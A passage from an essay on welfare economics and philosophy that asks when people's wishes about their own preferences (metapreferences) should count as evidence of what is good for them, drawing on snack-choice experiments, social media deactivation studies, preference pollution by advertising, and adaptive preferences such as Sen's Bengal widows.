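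People do not seem to have read the meta-choice question as one about happiness. Expected choices conflicted with predicted happiness or life satisfaction in 11 to 17 per cent of the Denver answers, depending on the wording, and in 22 per cent of the Cornell answers, excluding students who saw no difference. These figures are all below 28 per cent. But people may have read it as a question about what they ought to do. Some pairs set a more enjoyable option, such as going to a concert, against one that a person might consider right, such as going to a birthday. Someone who says she would want herself to go to the birthday may be telling us what she wants to want, or only that she knows what a good friend would do.

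### One snack and three rules

Suppose an evaluator has both a record of someone's choices and her stated meta-choices. Ferreira imagines a woman, Norah, who chooses an apple over a chocolate bar as a snack she will receive in a week. When the day comes and she can choose again, she takes the chocolate. He borrows the case from a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which 62 to 82 per cent of people who had chosen a healthy snack in advance switched to an unhealthy one on the day. The share depended on how hungry they were when they chose and how hungry they would be later.

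Bernheim and Rangel's framework, which the range of values for the two cities drew on, has a simple rule for such cases. Write A for the options available, d for the conditions of choice, such as the time of day, and C(A, d) for what the person chooses. Then

x is better than y if and only if y is not in C(A, d) for any (A, d) in which both x and y are available.

In words, x is better than y only if the person never chooses y when she could have x. Norah chose each snack once when the other was available, so neither is better by this rule, which leaves the real conflict in her choices unresolved.

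Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describes how economists argue for trusting one of Norah's two choices over the other. Some trust the early choice because she made it away from temptation. Others could trust the late one, because people may overthink a reward beforehand and appreciate it properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim finds neither argument obviously better, and Norah has no false belief about apples or chocolate that would justify discarding either choice.

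Ferreira lets Norah decide which of her past choices count. He calls a past choice confirmed if, at the time of the evaluation, she would want herself to make it again from the same options under the same conditions. He then applies Bernheim and Rangel's rule only to the confirmed choices. In his example, Norah says afterwards that she would want herself to take the chocolate in both situations. That confirms her choice of chocolate on the day but not her choice of the apple a week earlier, so chocolate is better for her. If she had said she would want the apple both times, the apple would be better. Ferreira also considers a rule that counts only choices made after careful thought, which would probably favour the apple whatever she said.

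| Rule | Choices that count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel | Both | Neither is better |
| Only considered choices | Apple, a week ahead | Apple is better |
| Confirmed choices | Chocolate, on the day | Chocolate is better |

The rules also disagree about people whose choices are consistent. If a woman has smoked at every opportunity for years, Bernheim and Rangel's rule, applied without discarding any of her choices, implies that smoking is better for her than not smoking. If she says that she would want herself not to smoke, Ferreira draws no conclusion either way, because she has confirmed none of those choices. He thinks even this result is useful to a government, which could keep smoking legal and offer free consultations to smokers who want to stop.

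Letting people disown choices can leave no option that counts as best. Suppose Norah chooses the apple over the chocolate, the chocolate over an orange and the orange over the apple, and confirms all three choices. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this circle by also requiring a choice from all three snacks together. If she takes the apple, she has chosen it when the orange was available, so the orange no longer counts as better than the apple. But if she disowns that choice, the circle returns and no snack is best.

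### Regret and approval afterwards

Confirmed choices take regret into account, since people usually don't want to repeat a choice they regret. They also allow for changes of mind. In another of Ferreira's examples, Norah used to order pork chops but now orders a vegetable roast because she has come to care about animal suffering. Bernheim and Rangel's rule counts her old orders against the roast indefinitely, but she can decline to confirm them.

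However, regret can depend on how things turned out. Someone who declines travel insurance and then loses her luggage may wish she had bought it, even if it was a bad buy given what she knew at the time. It would help to ask her what she would do next time if she knew only what she knew then.

Approval is harder to interpret, because the drivers and cyclists of the two cities might each sincerely confirm their choices. People also don't always regret going against their own happiness. Benjamin and colleagues asked their Cornell students about any cases where they had expected to choose one option but predicted that the other would make them happier. Only 7 per cent said these were mistakes, and 23 per cent thought they would regret them. Many mentioned their family's happiness or a long-term goal such as a career.

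### Making the wish cost something

A person can say she wants to use her phone less without giving anything up, but if she sets it to lock at nine every evening, she gives up something she may want at ten. Economists therefore offer people ways to restrict their own later choices and see who accepts. In one experiment that Ferreira mentions, 59 per cent of people chose to bind themselves to their earlier plan for how much work to do when offered the choice for free. This shows that they preferred to be bound, but they might have refused if it had cost a dollar.

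Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2022) tested commitment on a larger scale. In 2020 the researchers recruited American adults who used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube or a web browser on their phones. According to The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026), the experiment had 1,933 participants and ran in three-week periods. Some participants could set a daily time limit for each app, which they usually could not override immediately. The researchers also offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during one period, and told them about this bonus three weeks in advance.

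People who could set limits on their own use of the apps used them substantially less. The bonus also reduced use, and its effect persisted after the payments stopped, which suggests that using social media is partly a habit. Someone who understood this could have cut down as soon as she heard about the bonus, so that the habit would be weaker by the time she could earn money. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people pay too little attention to how habits form. Using a model based on these results, they estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

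The effect of the limits is good evidence that many people want to restrain themselves. The 31 per cent figure needs more care because it comes from a model, and the model counts some of what people do in the moment as a failure of control. An evaluator who trusted Norah's choice on the day might say that people enjoyed some of those minutes more than they had expected.

Demand for commitment can also understate how many people want to change. Someone who is sure she will stop after half an hour sees no need for a limit, and the experiment suggests that people are only partly aware of their self-control problems. Others may refuse a limit because they might need the phone in an emergency. Setting a limit is evidence that a person doesn't want to act on her desire to scroll, which Frankfurt would call a second-order volition, but she may not mind having the desire.

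What someone would pay to change the desire itself should come closer to measuring a metapreference. Suppose a smoker would pay £100 for a device that stops her smoking but leaves her craving cigarettes, and £300 for a treatment that also removes the craving. The extra £200 could be the value she places on not wanting cigarettes, or she could simply want to end an unpleasant craving, as she would a toothache, without minding that she is a person who likes cigarettes. A driver who would pay for lessons that make cycling enjoyable is a clearer case, because she could keep driving comfortably for the rest of her life. Even then, the amount depends on her income and on whether she believes the lessons work.

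Bernheim raises a deeper difficulty, which applies whenever we try to learn what is good for people by letting them choose between situations. A man can split some money equally with a partner or keep it all. He splits it because he would feel guilty otherwise, though he might be happier if somebody else handed him the whole sum. We could try to find out by letting him choose between deciding for himself and having someone else impose the unequal split. But if he picks the second, he is still responsible for the result, so he may refuse out of the same guilt. Similarly, when a smoker pays for treatment because her children are watching, her payment shows that she wants to be seen trying, and perhaps also that she wants to change.

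### Wanting a product not to exist

A student who uses TikTok every day may say that she wishes it did not exist. She may object to her own desire to use it, as the unwilling addict does, or only to everyone else's use of it. If all her friends are on it, she may sensibly prefer using it to being left out, but prefer a campus without TikTok to either.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured these preferences separately among American college students. They first asked how much money students would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everybody else stayed. They then asked the same question on the supposition that the researchers had also asked the other participating students at their university to leave for money. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants to leave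 together. The answers could affect what happened, because the researchers told students that they would select some people and make them real offers. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report these averages for current users:

| Four weeks of deactivation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves and others stay | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
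| The student leaves after others have been asked to | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participants leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

An economist who looked only at the first row would conclude that TikTok is worth $55 a month to its users. To see what is wrong with that, write u(1, X) for the value of using TikTok when a share X of other students use it, and u(0, X) for the value of staying off it. Let the value be zero when nobody uses it, and treat everyone leaving together as if TikTok did not exist. The last row then gives u(1, X) = −24, and the first gives u(1, X) − u(0, X) = 55. It follows that

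u(0, X) = −24 − 55 = −79.

The average user would be $79 worse off as the only person without TikTok than if nobody had it. Using it reduces that loss to $24. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product they would prefer didn't exist.

A phone lock would help the unwilling addict, but it would leave this average student worse off, at −79 instead of −24. She would need an agreement with the other students, or a rule that applied to all of them. She may have no metapreference and no problem of self-control. In a draft of the same paper, Bursztyn and colleagues (2024) note that such traps can arise even when everyone is fully rational. One student can be in both situations, and some users named addiction when the researchers asked why they stayed. The most common reason was fear of missing out, which 76 per cent of Instagram users and 40 per cent of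 TikTok users gave as their main one.

Doubts about whether the joint deactivation would happen could have distorted these amounts. The researchers promised to carry it out only if they recruited more than two thirds of the students at a university, and their recruitment panel contained about 7 per cent of undergraduates at the colleges concerned. Participants in the Instagram study nevertheless put the chance that it would go ahead at about 45 per cent on average. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, which suggests that doubts about the plan did not produce the negative figures. Students also put a large positive value on navigation apps in the same kind of experiment, so they were not just expressing a dislike of technology companies.

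Selection is a bigger worry. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users were willing to take part. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed, so the averages probably make Instagram look worse than it is for students in general. The evidence on people who do not use Instagram is weaker still. The 2026 brief reports that 56 per cent of them would pay for everyone to leave, but the sample described in the draft included only 25 of them.

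The direct question and the paid measure also gave different results. Among TikTok users, 60 per cent put a negative value on the platform's existence when money was involved, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, the direct figure was higher, at 57 per cent against 46 per cent on the paid measure. Individual students' answers to the two questions were strongly correlated, so they measure something in common. But the paid measure covered only a month on the student's own campus, and a student could welcome a month without TikTok as a holiday and still be sorry to live in a world without it.

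Survey questions with no money at stake have suggested traps in other markets. In a 2023 draft of the paper, 44 per cent of people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex said they would prefer a world without any of those brands. Among iPhone owners, 91 per cent said they would rather Apple released a new model every other year than every year. The TikTok results show that such percentages can change a good deal when money is involved.

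### Signs of a bad measurement

An evaluator should be suspicious if people's answers change with the wording or order of the questions. Benjamin and colleagues asked students how each option would affect twelve aspects of life, and then estimated how much each aspect counted in their expected choices. Aspects near the top of the list appeared to count for more, and happiness appeared to count for less as one of the twelve than when the researchers asked about it separately. Rating scales are another problem because, as Bernheim points out, people may use the middle for whatever is normal for them. On a scale from one to seven, someone who has wished for years to depend less on her phone might therefore circle a four.

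People's answers also depend on who will hear them. Bernheim imagines a policy that cuts incomes by 5 per cent and also spreads a norm against complaining, after which people might report that they are happier. People can also hide a wish for change. In UBS Center's *Why we choose what we do not want* (2026), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott describes research in Saudi Arabia, where men were privately much more liberal about women working outside the home than they believed their neighbours to be. When they learned what others thought, their behaviour changed quickly. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suspects that young people hide their dislike of social media in the same way, because each assumes that the others love it. Private answers are therefore more informative, and it is useful to ask people what they think others will say.

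Mood and timing can mislead people about what they want, even when they are honest and have no audience. Ferreira describes Norah, who enjoys a theatre matinee one Wednesday but tells a friend the following Wednesday, after a night out drinking, that she would not want to go again. Her friend is right not to invite her that day, but would be wrong to conclude that she doesn't like the theatre. Asking her on several days would have shown that she does.

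Ferreira proposes collecting meta-choices under better conditions. The evaluator could give people relevant information, phrase the question in several ways, point out inconsistencies and ask them to sign an oath to tell the truth. These are sensible precautions, but the evaluator has to decide which information is relevant and which phrasings are fair. Norah's verdict on her own choices then depends partly on the evaluator's judgement, which Ferreira had hoped to keep out.

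If people say they want to change but none of them will give up even a little money or time for it, they may only be being polite. The sacrifice should be small, though, and the help on offer should have some chance of working. A smoker who has tried nicotine patches three times may still want to quit but refuse to buy a fourth packet because she expects it to fail.

The education ministry could use these checks with the girls who say they wish they cared more about study. It could ask them again a month later, in different words and out of their parents' hearing, before considering whether that wish should count for more than their preference for work. It could also offer a free Saturday class an hour's walk away. If a girl comes every week, she probably meant what she said. If she doesn't come, the ministry should find out whether her family needed her to work on Saturdays before deciding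 that she didn't mean it.

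## Deciding whether a metapreference should overrule the preference it judges

Suppose one of the girls has walked to the Saturday class every week for three months. She has told the ministry twice, in private, that she wishes she cared more about study. But she still says she would rather start work than go to the new school. The ministry now has good evidence of both her preference and her metapreference, and has to decide which shows what is good for her.

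The case for trusting the metapreference starts from the idea that the person identifies with it and not with the preference it judges. Frankfurt's unwilling addict regards his craving almost as an intruder, but the wish to be rid of it as his own. Other writers have applied this distinction to welfare. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* separates preferences that people identify with from those they don't, and *What I really really want* (2025) defends the view that some of our existing preferences have a special status and that satisfying them is good for us.

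Identification also lets an evaluator criticise a want by the person's own standards. If a doctor tells a smoker that cigarettes are bad for her, she can answer that she cares less about a long life than he does, but that answer doesn't help her if she herself wishes to be free of the craving. Judging wants this way appeals to economists, who have long been reluctant to tell people what they should like.

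### Who pays for a craving

The economist David George (2001) applied this kind of criticism to markets in *Preference Pollution*. He argued that markets shape tastes badly, and that economists can show this with their own definition of efficiency. Cowen (1993), in *The Scope and Limits of Preference Sovereignty*, notes that economists ordinarily define gains from trade relative to fixed preferences. They therefore count a gain whenever a willing smoker buys cigarettes, however she came to want them.

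We can see what they miss by having her rank combinations of a taste and a purchase. The invented amounts below show what each combination is worth to her per week, before subtracting what she pays for any cigarettes.

| Her situation | Worth to her |
|---|---|
| No craving, no cigarettes | £20 |
| Craving, with cigarettes | £15 |
| Craving, without cigarettes | £5 |

Suppose a tobacco company spends £1 a week on advertising that gives her the craving. Her cigarettes cost £2 to make, and she pays £8 for them. Once she has the craving, she is right to buy, because buying leaves her with £15 − £8 = £7 and going without leaves her with £5. An economist who takes the craving as given would count a gain of £2 for her and £6 for the company. But without the advertising she would have had £20, so she has lost £13. The company has made £5 after paying for the advertising, so together they are £8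 worse off.

The company advertises anyway because it doesn't have to compensate her for the £13. George argues that this is because the law recognises no property rights in a person's own preferences, so a firm can change them without buying her permission. If the company had needed her consent, she would have asked for at least £13 a week, and it would not have advertised. A factory allowed to empty its waste into a river can likewise ignore the harm to people downstream.

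Firms also have too little reason to give people tastes they would welcome. A radio producer who teaches his listeners to love birdsong benefits them but can't charge for it, since birdsong is free. George concludes that markets change preferences for the worse too often and for the better too rarely, as judged by the people whose preferences change. In *Unpreferred Preferences* (2001) he argues that the problem has been growing, partly because people now buy much of what they used to make for themselves. A bakery might have reason to give a customer a craving she will regret, but a woman who bakes her own bread has no reason to give herself one.

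The objection that a craving is unlike dirty water weakens George's conclusion. The smoker bears most of the harm herself, so she has every reason to avoid the craving, and she can also buy a remedy. People do pay for courses that help them stop smoking or enjoy classical music, and this smoker would pay up to £13 a week for a cure. The harm therefore depends on how much people must pay to change their tastes back, which the ranking does not show. But she would still be paying one firm to undo what another had done to her, and she could have avoided the craving only by foreseeing it.

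The ranking also gives her metapreference less power than it first seems to. While she still has the craving, taking away her cigarettes makes her worse off, dropping her from £7 to £5. In *Coping Rationally with Unpreferred Preferences* (1998), George finds that ruling out some of a person's future choices leaves her better off if it changes her preferences in a way she prefers. So if her craving fades after a few months without cigarettes, she gets back to £20. In *Shaping people's preferences*, Kniess describes tobacco policies meant to discourage, eliminate and prevent the preference for smoking itself.

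An unwilling addict may rank the combinations differently. If his main objection is that the craving moves him to act, he may prefer craving without cigarettes to craving with them, and then taking the cigarettes away serves his wish. The evaluator has to know a person's ranking before she can say what his metapreference supports.

### Whether it is only one more preference

Both the smoker's wish and her craving are her own. The philosopher Gary Watson used this point against Frankfurt in his 1975 paper "Free Agency". He argued that a desire about a desire is still a desire, so bringing it into a conflict only adds another competing desire. A person might even be a wanton about her second-order desires and not care which of them wins. Cowen warned in a 1991 essay that people sometimes need to be freed from their own rules as well as from their impulses. A dieter may be harmed by her wish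 to have no appetite for cake.

In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, DesRoches gives the example of Joe, who is in a cafeteria with enough money for a slice of cake or a piece of fruit. In front of the mirror at home, he regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, he thinks life should have room for small pleasures and spontaneity. Both views reflect something that matters to him, so it isn't obvious why the one he holds at the mirror should overrule the other.

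DesRoches answers by looking at a hundred such choices together. Whenever Joe is about to choose, he wants cake this time and fruit on all the other occasions. If he acts on that want every time, he ends up with a hundred slices of cake. Yet he prefers a hundred pieces of fruit to a hundred slices of cake at every moment, even when the cake is in front of him. His regret at the mirror therefore reflects a preference he also holds in the cafeteria, so the evaluator can side with it without claiming that it belongs to a higher or truer self.

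The same reasoning shows when the craving should take priority. DesRoches borrows the idea of a threshold of immediacy from the philosopher David Gauthier. A craving is above the threshold if Joe, at the moment he feels it, would be willing to act on every craving of that strength. A craving for cake at a wedding might pass this test when an everyday craving would not. Joe's plan may also allow for some cake from the start, since one slice in a hundred meals hardly makes a diet unhealthy. And if he reconsiders and comes to care less about his health, nobody should hold him to the old plan.

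This seems the best reply to Watson and Cowen, but it protects only some metapreferences. A man who would take a hundred slices of cake whenever he smelled cake, and a hundred pieces of fruit whenever he didn't, has no ranking that he holds in both situations. The reply therefore doesn't settle whether his preference in the cafeteria or his preference in front of the mirror should prevail.

Watson thought that what matters is whether a desire fits what a person values, and DesRoches takes a similar view. He supposes that Joe is committed to his own health. Joe believes he has good reasons for this commitment, feels strongly about it, and keeps it across situations. When Joe follows a plan based on it, his choices express what DesRoches calls values-based preferences, which he thinks might be described as a subset of metapreferences. A passing wish to like opera would not qualify as a values-based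 preference. DesRoches treats the satisfaction of values-based preferences as evidence that Joe is better off, but does not claim that being better off consists in satisfying them.

That caution is wise, because people can identify with things that do them no good. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, defends the view that it is good for people to realise goals, activities and relationships with which they strongly and stably identify. Among the difficulties he lists for this view are self-sacrifice and values that do not fit a person's physical and emotional needs. A nurse may be wholly committed to working through an epidemic, and glad not to be someone who would leave. We can learn a good deal about what she values from her metapreference, but the work may still ruin her health. Sen's prisoner had the same kind of wish when he ranked silence above confession for the common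 good. To learn about welfare, an evaluator needs a wish that the person has for her own sake.

### Why stop at the second level

If a metapreference can overrule a preference, a higher metapreference could presumably overrule it in turn. A dieter who wants not to want cake may also want to be less severe with herself, and we could keep asking how she feels about each further want. Takashi Hayashi's *Meta-preference, endogenous preference formation and dynamic choice* (2024) cites work by Marcus Pivato on a decision maker who evaluates her life together with her own preferences, then has to evaluate that evaluation, and so on forever. Pivato asked whether such an infinite hierarchy exists and is well defined. Even if it does, its levels may never come to agree.

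Frankfurt came to think that a person can stop questioning her preferences without being arbitrary, just as someone checking a sum can. If she adds the figures again and gets the same answer, she may reasonably stop unless she has reason to expect a different result. On this view, a metapreference has no special authority just because it is second-level. A dieter who wishes she wanted less cake can accept that wish if further thought doesn't change it, but if she finds that she resents being so strict with herself, she has to keep thinking.

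An evaluator can apply this rule in practice. Most people have probably never formed a third-order preference about cake, and she can look for one where there are signs of conflict, such as shame about being ashamed. But the comparison with checking a sum also raises a problem, because someone who always forgets to carry the one will get the same wrong total however often they check.

### Earlier and later selves

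Joe changes his mind between the mirror and the cafeteria, but other people change theirs permanently. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and in middle age he does ask.

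The young man did not want to acquire a landowner's preferences, and the middle-aged man may be just as glad to have outgrown a student's. Each man's metapreference favours the preferences he has at the time, so asking them what they want to want does not settle whose preferences should count. The wife's promise may decide the matter for her, but an evaluator of the husband's welfare has made no such promise.

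Krister Bykvist considered a case in which you will prefer to be single if you marry and prefer to be married if you stay single. He argued that how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it is irrelevant to what you prudently ought to do. That seems right for the marriage case, where the sensible question is how much you would mind each life while living it. It is harder to accept for Voorhoeve's Paul, since the horror of banking he feels as an artist would stop counting as soon as he became a banker. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), would instead have a person weigh the values of her past, present and future selves together. Her present metapreference would then count towards the decision, but its influence would depend on how much weight it received.

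A defender of metapreferences can reply that in ordinary life somebody has to choose now, and only the present self is available to do it. Hayashi models in detail what that self would be doing. He starts from a puzzle about the remark "I want to acquire taste for complex music." If the speaker already likes complex music, she has no taste to acquire, and if she doesn't, it is odd for her to pay for the chance to spend her evenings listening to it.

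Hayashi's solution is that she cares about her successor, the person she will be next year, and judges that this person will be happier with the new taste. At each date she ranks triples (c, z′, θ′), where c is what she consumes now, z′ is her life from the next period onwards, and θ′ is the preference that she hands on to her successor. The successor ranks triples in turn, so each preference is also a metapreference about the next one. He imposes two axioms:

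- What she consumes now does not affect how she ranks the pairs (z′, θ′).
- For any given θ′, she ranks her successor's possible lives in the same order as the successor will.

He proves that her utility then takes the form

U(c, z′, θ′) = W(c, φ(U′(z′))).

Here U′ is the successor's own utility, φ rescales it from the present self's point of view, and W combines the result with present consumption. The function φ depends on the tastes of both selves and is higher when the present self is comfortable with the taste she is passing on.

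Suppose the music lover's successor would score her year at 5 with the old taste and 9 with the new one. The present self counts the 5 in full but marks the 9 down to 7 because she finds the new person a little strange. If W simply adds the two parts, she will give up to 2 units of present consumption for lessons. If she had marked the 9 down to 4, she would have refused the lessons even if they were free. Paul the artist is in this second position when he considers becoming a banker.

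The model can explain why someone would pay to acquire a taste, which is difficult with a single fixed ranking. It is less useful to an outsider judging her welfare because, as Hayashi points out, an observer could not separate the successor's utility from the present self's rescaling of it. If she pays 2 for the lessons, she may expect a utility of 9 and mark it down to 7, or expect 7 and count it in full. Her payment shows that she wants the change, but not how much better off it will make her.

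The second axiom also rules out the hardest conflicts. It requires the young nobleman to agree that, if he does come to think like a landowner, keeping the land will be better for him. He doesn't believe this, which is why he needs his wife's promise.

Hayashi's model avoids an endless regress because it has a final period, in which people rank only consumption, and the layers build up from there to the present. But he takes the top layer as given. The first self has a metapreference that nobody chose, and her whole life course follows from it and from what she can afford. Hayashi acknowledges that endogenous preferences in such a model must ultimately come from some "time-0" preference. He compares how she treats her successor to how a parent invests in a child's personality. In real life, parents and schools do much of this shaping before the child has a self that could be consulted.

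What she can afford matters too. Hayashi applies the model to patience, which people can build up, like savings, at some cost. In earlier work, he found that people who start above a threshold of wealth and patience invest in becoming more patient, so they save more, which leads them to invest in patience again. People who start below it let their patience decay and their savings shrink. Two people who start out equally patient can therefore end up with very different patience and savings because one began with less money. Each approves of every step when taking it, so the poorer one's approval doesn't show that her circumstances were good for her.

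### Higher wants and lower satisfaction

Someone who has acquired a taste for complex music may also find that most concerts now disappoint her. Berggren (2026) models this in *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation*. He draws on Schopenhauer's idea that people raise their expectations as their circumstances improve, so the pleasure of an improvement fades. He also draws on the economist Frank Knight's claim that welfare depends partly on learning to want better and more demanding things. People in the model invest in their own development, which is valuable in itself but also raises the standard by which they judge their lives.

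A simplified example shows how a woman's reported satisfaction can fall while her welfare rises. Her reported satisfaction is the quality of her life minus the quality she expects. Before university her life scores 6 and she expects 4, so she reports 2. Afterwards her life scores 8, but she expects 7, so she reports 1. If she has also gained 3 units of personal development, each worth v, her welfare has gone from 2 to 1 + 3v. University has then made her better off if v is more than one third and worse off if it is less.

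In Berggren's own model, people choose how much to invest over time. Once development has positive value, their best path involves sustained growth and rising expectations. People can then report less satisfaction in surveys even as their lives improve by the broader standard. This would be a serious problem for the education ministry if it planned to judge the school by asking pupils how satisfied they were, because the girls might come to expect more of their lives than the district can offer.

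Choosing v is a value judgement. If v is zero, the same figures mean that the university makes its students unhappy for no good reason. The satisfaction data cannot determine v, and Knight's belief in higher wants is the sort of outside standard that metapreferences were supposed to make unnecessary. The woman could supply v herself by saying that she prefers her present standards to her old contentment. But she would be applying the standards she acquired at university, and at the age of eighteen she might have set v to zero.

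This reasoning could also be abused, since the head of a miserable school could always claim that his pupils complain because he has refined their tastes. Berggren recommends that governments supplement satisfaction surveys with measures of how expectations are changing and with indicators of meaning and personal growth. These would help to expose a false claim, because the head would have to show some growth, but the ministry would still not know how much lost satisfaction that growth justifies.

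### When the wish and the want have the same source

The people considered so far disagree with themselves at least sometimes. "Servility and Self-Respect", a 1973 essay by the philosopher Thomas Hill, describes a woman who doesn't. She is utterly devoted to serving her husband. She wears the clothes he likes, invites the guests he wants, and moves to another city for his career, counting her own friendships as unimportant by comparison. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She is happy, and she believes that serving her family is a woman's proper role. Hill objected that she fails to appreciate her moral standing as an equal, which is a separate issue from her welfare. But she is also a difficult case for anyone who relies on metapreferences, because if we asked whether she wants to have the preferences she has, she would say yes.

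If the same upbringing taught her both to defer and to approve of deferring, her approval is like the second total of the person who forgets to carry the one. We can say how much it is worth as evidence. Let G be the hypothesis that deference is good for her, and E her endorsement of it. By Bayes' rule, E multiplies the odds in favour of G by

P(E if G is true) / P(E if G is false).

Suppose that among women brought up as she was, 95 per cent would endorse deference if it were good for them, and 90 per cent would endorse it if it were bad. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06. An evaluator who was 50 per cent confident that deference is good for her would become about 51 per cent confident on learning that she endorses it.

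We learn more from a woman with the same upbringing who says she wishes she were less deferential. On the same figures, 10 per cent of such women would say this if deference were bad for them and 5 per cent if it were good. Her saying it therefore doubles the odds that deference is bad for her, raising the probability from 50 per cent to 67 per cent. A metapreference that goes against a person's circumstances is better evidence than one her circumstances would have produced anyway.

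An upbringing does not by itself discredit the preferences it produces, since every preference has a history. A violinist's daughter may love the violin, and be glad that she does, entirely because of her parents. Her approval is evidence that the violin suits her if she would have withheld it had the violin been wrong for her. She probably would have, since children who hate practising usually come to say so, even in musical families. If 90 per cent of those whom the violin suits endorse it, and only 30 per cent of those whom it doesn't, her endorsement triples the odds that it suits her.

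In *Agentic preferences*, Fabian and Dold (2022) describe a process that ought to make approval sensitive in this way. They ask which preferences a government may appeal to when it nudges people, for example by moving the vegetables to the front of a cafeteria. In this process, a person starts with an idea of who she would like to be and who she ought to be. She acts on it, notices how she feels and how others respond, and adjusts. Someone who dreams of becoming an astronaut might join a gymnastics club and take a course in astrochemistry. If she keeps missing training and doesn't mind, she probably never wanted to be an astronaut very much. If she loves the chemistry, she may do better as a researcher on the ground.

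Fabian and Dold call a preference agentic when it has been through many such rounds. They list seven signs of an agentic preference, and think a policymaker can act without finding them all. The signs include serving a larger goal, fitting with the rest of the person's identity, showing up in repeated choices, needing little willpower, and satisfying her about as much as she expected. School-leavers have had hardly any practice at choosing a degree, so their preferences about degrees are unlikely to show many of these signs, but their preferences in music probably will. When someone's agentic preferences conflict, Fabian and Dold advise against nudging her, so that she can resolve the conflict herself.

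This improves on asking people what they want to want, because experience can prove a metapreference wrong. The would-be astronaut learns something she could not have learned from an interview. But the deferential wife could show all seven signs. She has made the same choices for years, she makes them easily, and they fit her idea of who she is. She learned partly from other people's approval, and her neighbours may approve of deferential wives. Fabian and Dold also report evidence that people prefer to be judged in ways that match how they see themselves, even when the judgement is unflattering. A woman who thinks little of her own interests may therefore be most comfortable among people who also think little of them.

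Psychologists who study motivation distinguish what people do because they value it from what they do because they have learned to pressure themselves, as when someone works only to earn a parent's approval. If the wife would feel guilt or dread on the day she bought a coat her husband disliked, her deference may depend on that kind of pressure. But Hill describes her as content, so she may feel neither.

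Another approach requires people to know what influences their choices. It develops the proposal in *The view from manywhere* that people should look at a choice from several contexts. An evaluator should not simply defer to a choice if it depends on an influence that the chooser doesn't know about and might consider irrelevant if she did. The chooser must also accept the influence. A smoker, for example, may understand that advertising gave her the craving and still wish that it hadn't.

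Joe's commitment to his health could pass all these tests. The deferential wife could satisfy DesRoches's description of a value commitment, since she has reasons for her way of life, cares about it and has kept to it for years. Under the knowledge condition, the evaluator can at least tell the wife how other women in the town live and how girls there learn what to expect of marriage, and then ask her again. But the wife may say that she is grateful for that upbringing, and the evaluator can't tell from that answer alone whether the wife has considered the matter freely or is applying what she learned as a girl.

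These approaches, like preference laundering, are less useful when a policy will change a person's values as well as her tastes, as opening a school might.

### When a metapreference can support a judgement about welfare

The smoker who wants to lose her craving is about the strongest case for letting a metapreference overrule a preference. She wants the change for her own sake, she still wants it while she smokes, and tobacco advertising is unlikely to have taught her to want it. If she also knows roughly what stopping would involve, her wish is good evidence that she would be better off without the craving. The wish supports helping her lose the craving, but it supports taking her cigarettes away only if that would probably end the craving, or if she would rather endure the craving than smoke.

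The evidence is much weaker if any of this is missing. The nurse's wish concerns other people, so it can't show that her work is good for her. The nobleman at twenty and the nobleman at fifty each approve of themselves, so an evaluator who lets one of them decide has chosen between them on some other ground. The deferential wife's approval is little evidence that her life is good for her, because she would probably approve whether or not it was. That doesn't show that her life is bad for her, so the evaluator has to look at something else, such as her health, her friendships or what would happen to her if her husband left.

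The girl who comes every Saturday knows hardly anyone who has studied past childhood, and nobody at home encourages her to. Her wish to care more about study goes against nearly everything around her, so the ministry should give it considerable weight as evidence about her welfare, provided that she didn't get it from the Saturday teacher. The wish more directly supports giving her the chance to develop an interest in study than sending her to school while she still dislikes it.

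Most of her classmates say they are content as they are. The ministry can learn very little from this until it knows whether girls in the district would say the same even if leaving school early were bad for them.

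## Deciding whether unjust hierarchy has shaped a preference

The ministry could interpret the classmates' contentment more easily if it knew how people in a similar position describe harms that others can measure. Poor health is one such harm, since a doctor can examine a person who says she feels fine. Sen's best-known evidence comes from Singur, near Calcutta, where the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed residents in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only about one widow in forty did. Almost all the difference came from the vaguer answer, "indifferent", which no widow gave.

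Sen discussed the survey in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) as a case of people understating a deprivation they had come to accept. It would be surprising if the widows were really so much healthier. Most rural jobs in India involve hard physical labour, and caste norms often discourage widows from working at all, according to Jensen's *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*.

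Some of the difference may still have been real. Jensen notes that Indian husbands are about six years older than their wives, so women tend to lose their spouses at a younger age than men do. Widowers also remarry more often than widows, and Rahman (1993), in *Gender differences in marriage and mortality for older adults in rural Bangladesh*, found some evidence that healthier men are more likely to remarry. Remarriage could therefore leave a much less healthy group of widowers. Suppose that 20 of every 100 men who lose their wives are in poor health, and that three quarters of the healthy ones remarry but none of the unhealthy ones do. That leaves 20 widowers in poor health and 20 in good health, so half of them would truthfully report a problem.

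But if healthy widowers had left the group by remarrying, we would expect many more widowers than widows to call themselves ill, and the two groups hardly differed on that answer. Remarriage also doesn't explain why so few widows reported anything wrong a year after a famine. A widow who depended on her in-laws for food may also have thought it unwise to complain to a stranger. If so, she was hiding her opinion of her health, and we learn less from the survey about what she had come to accept.

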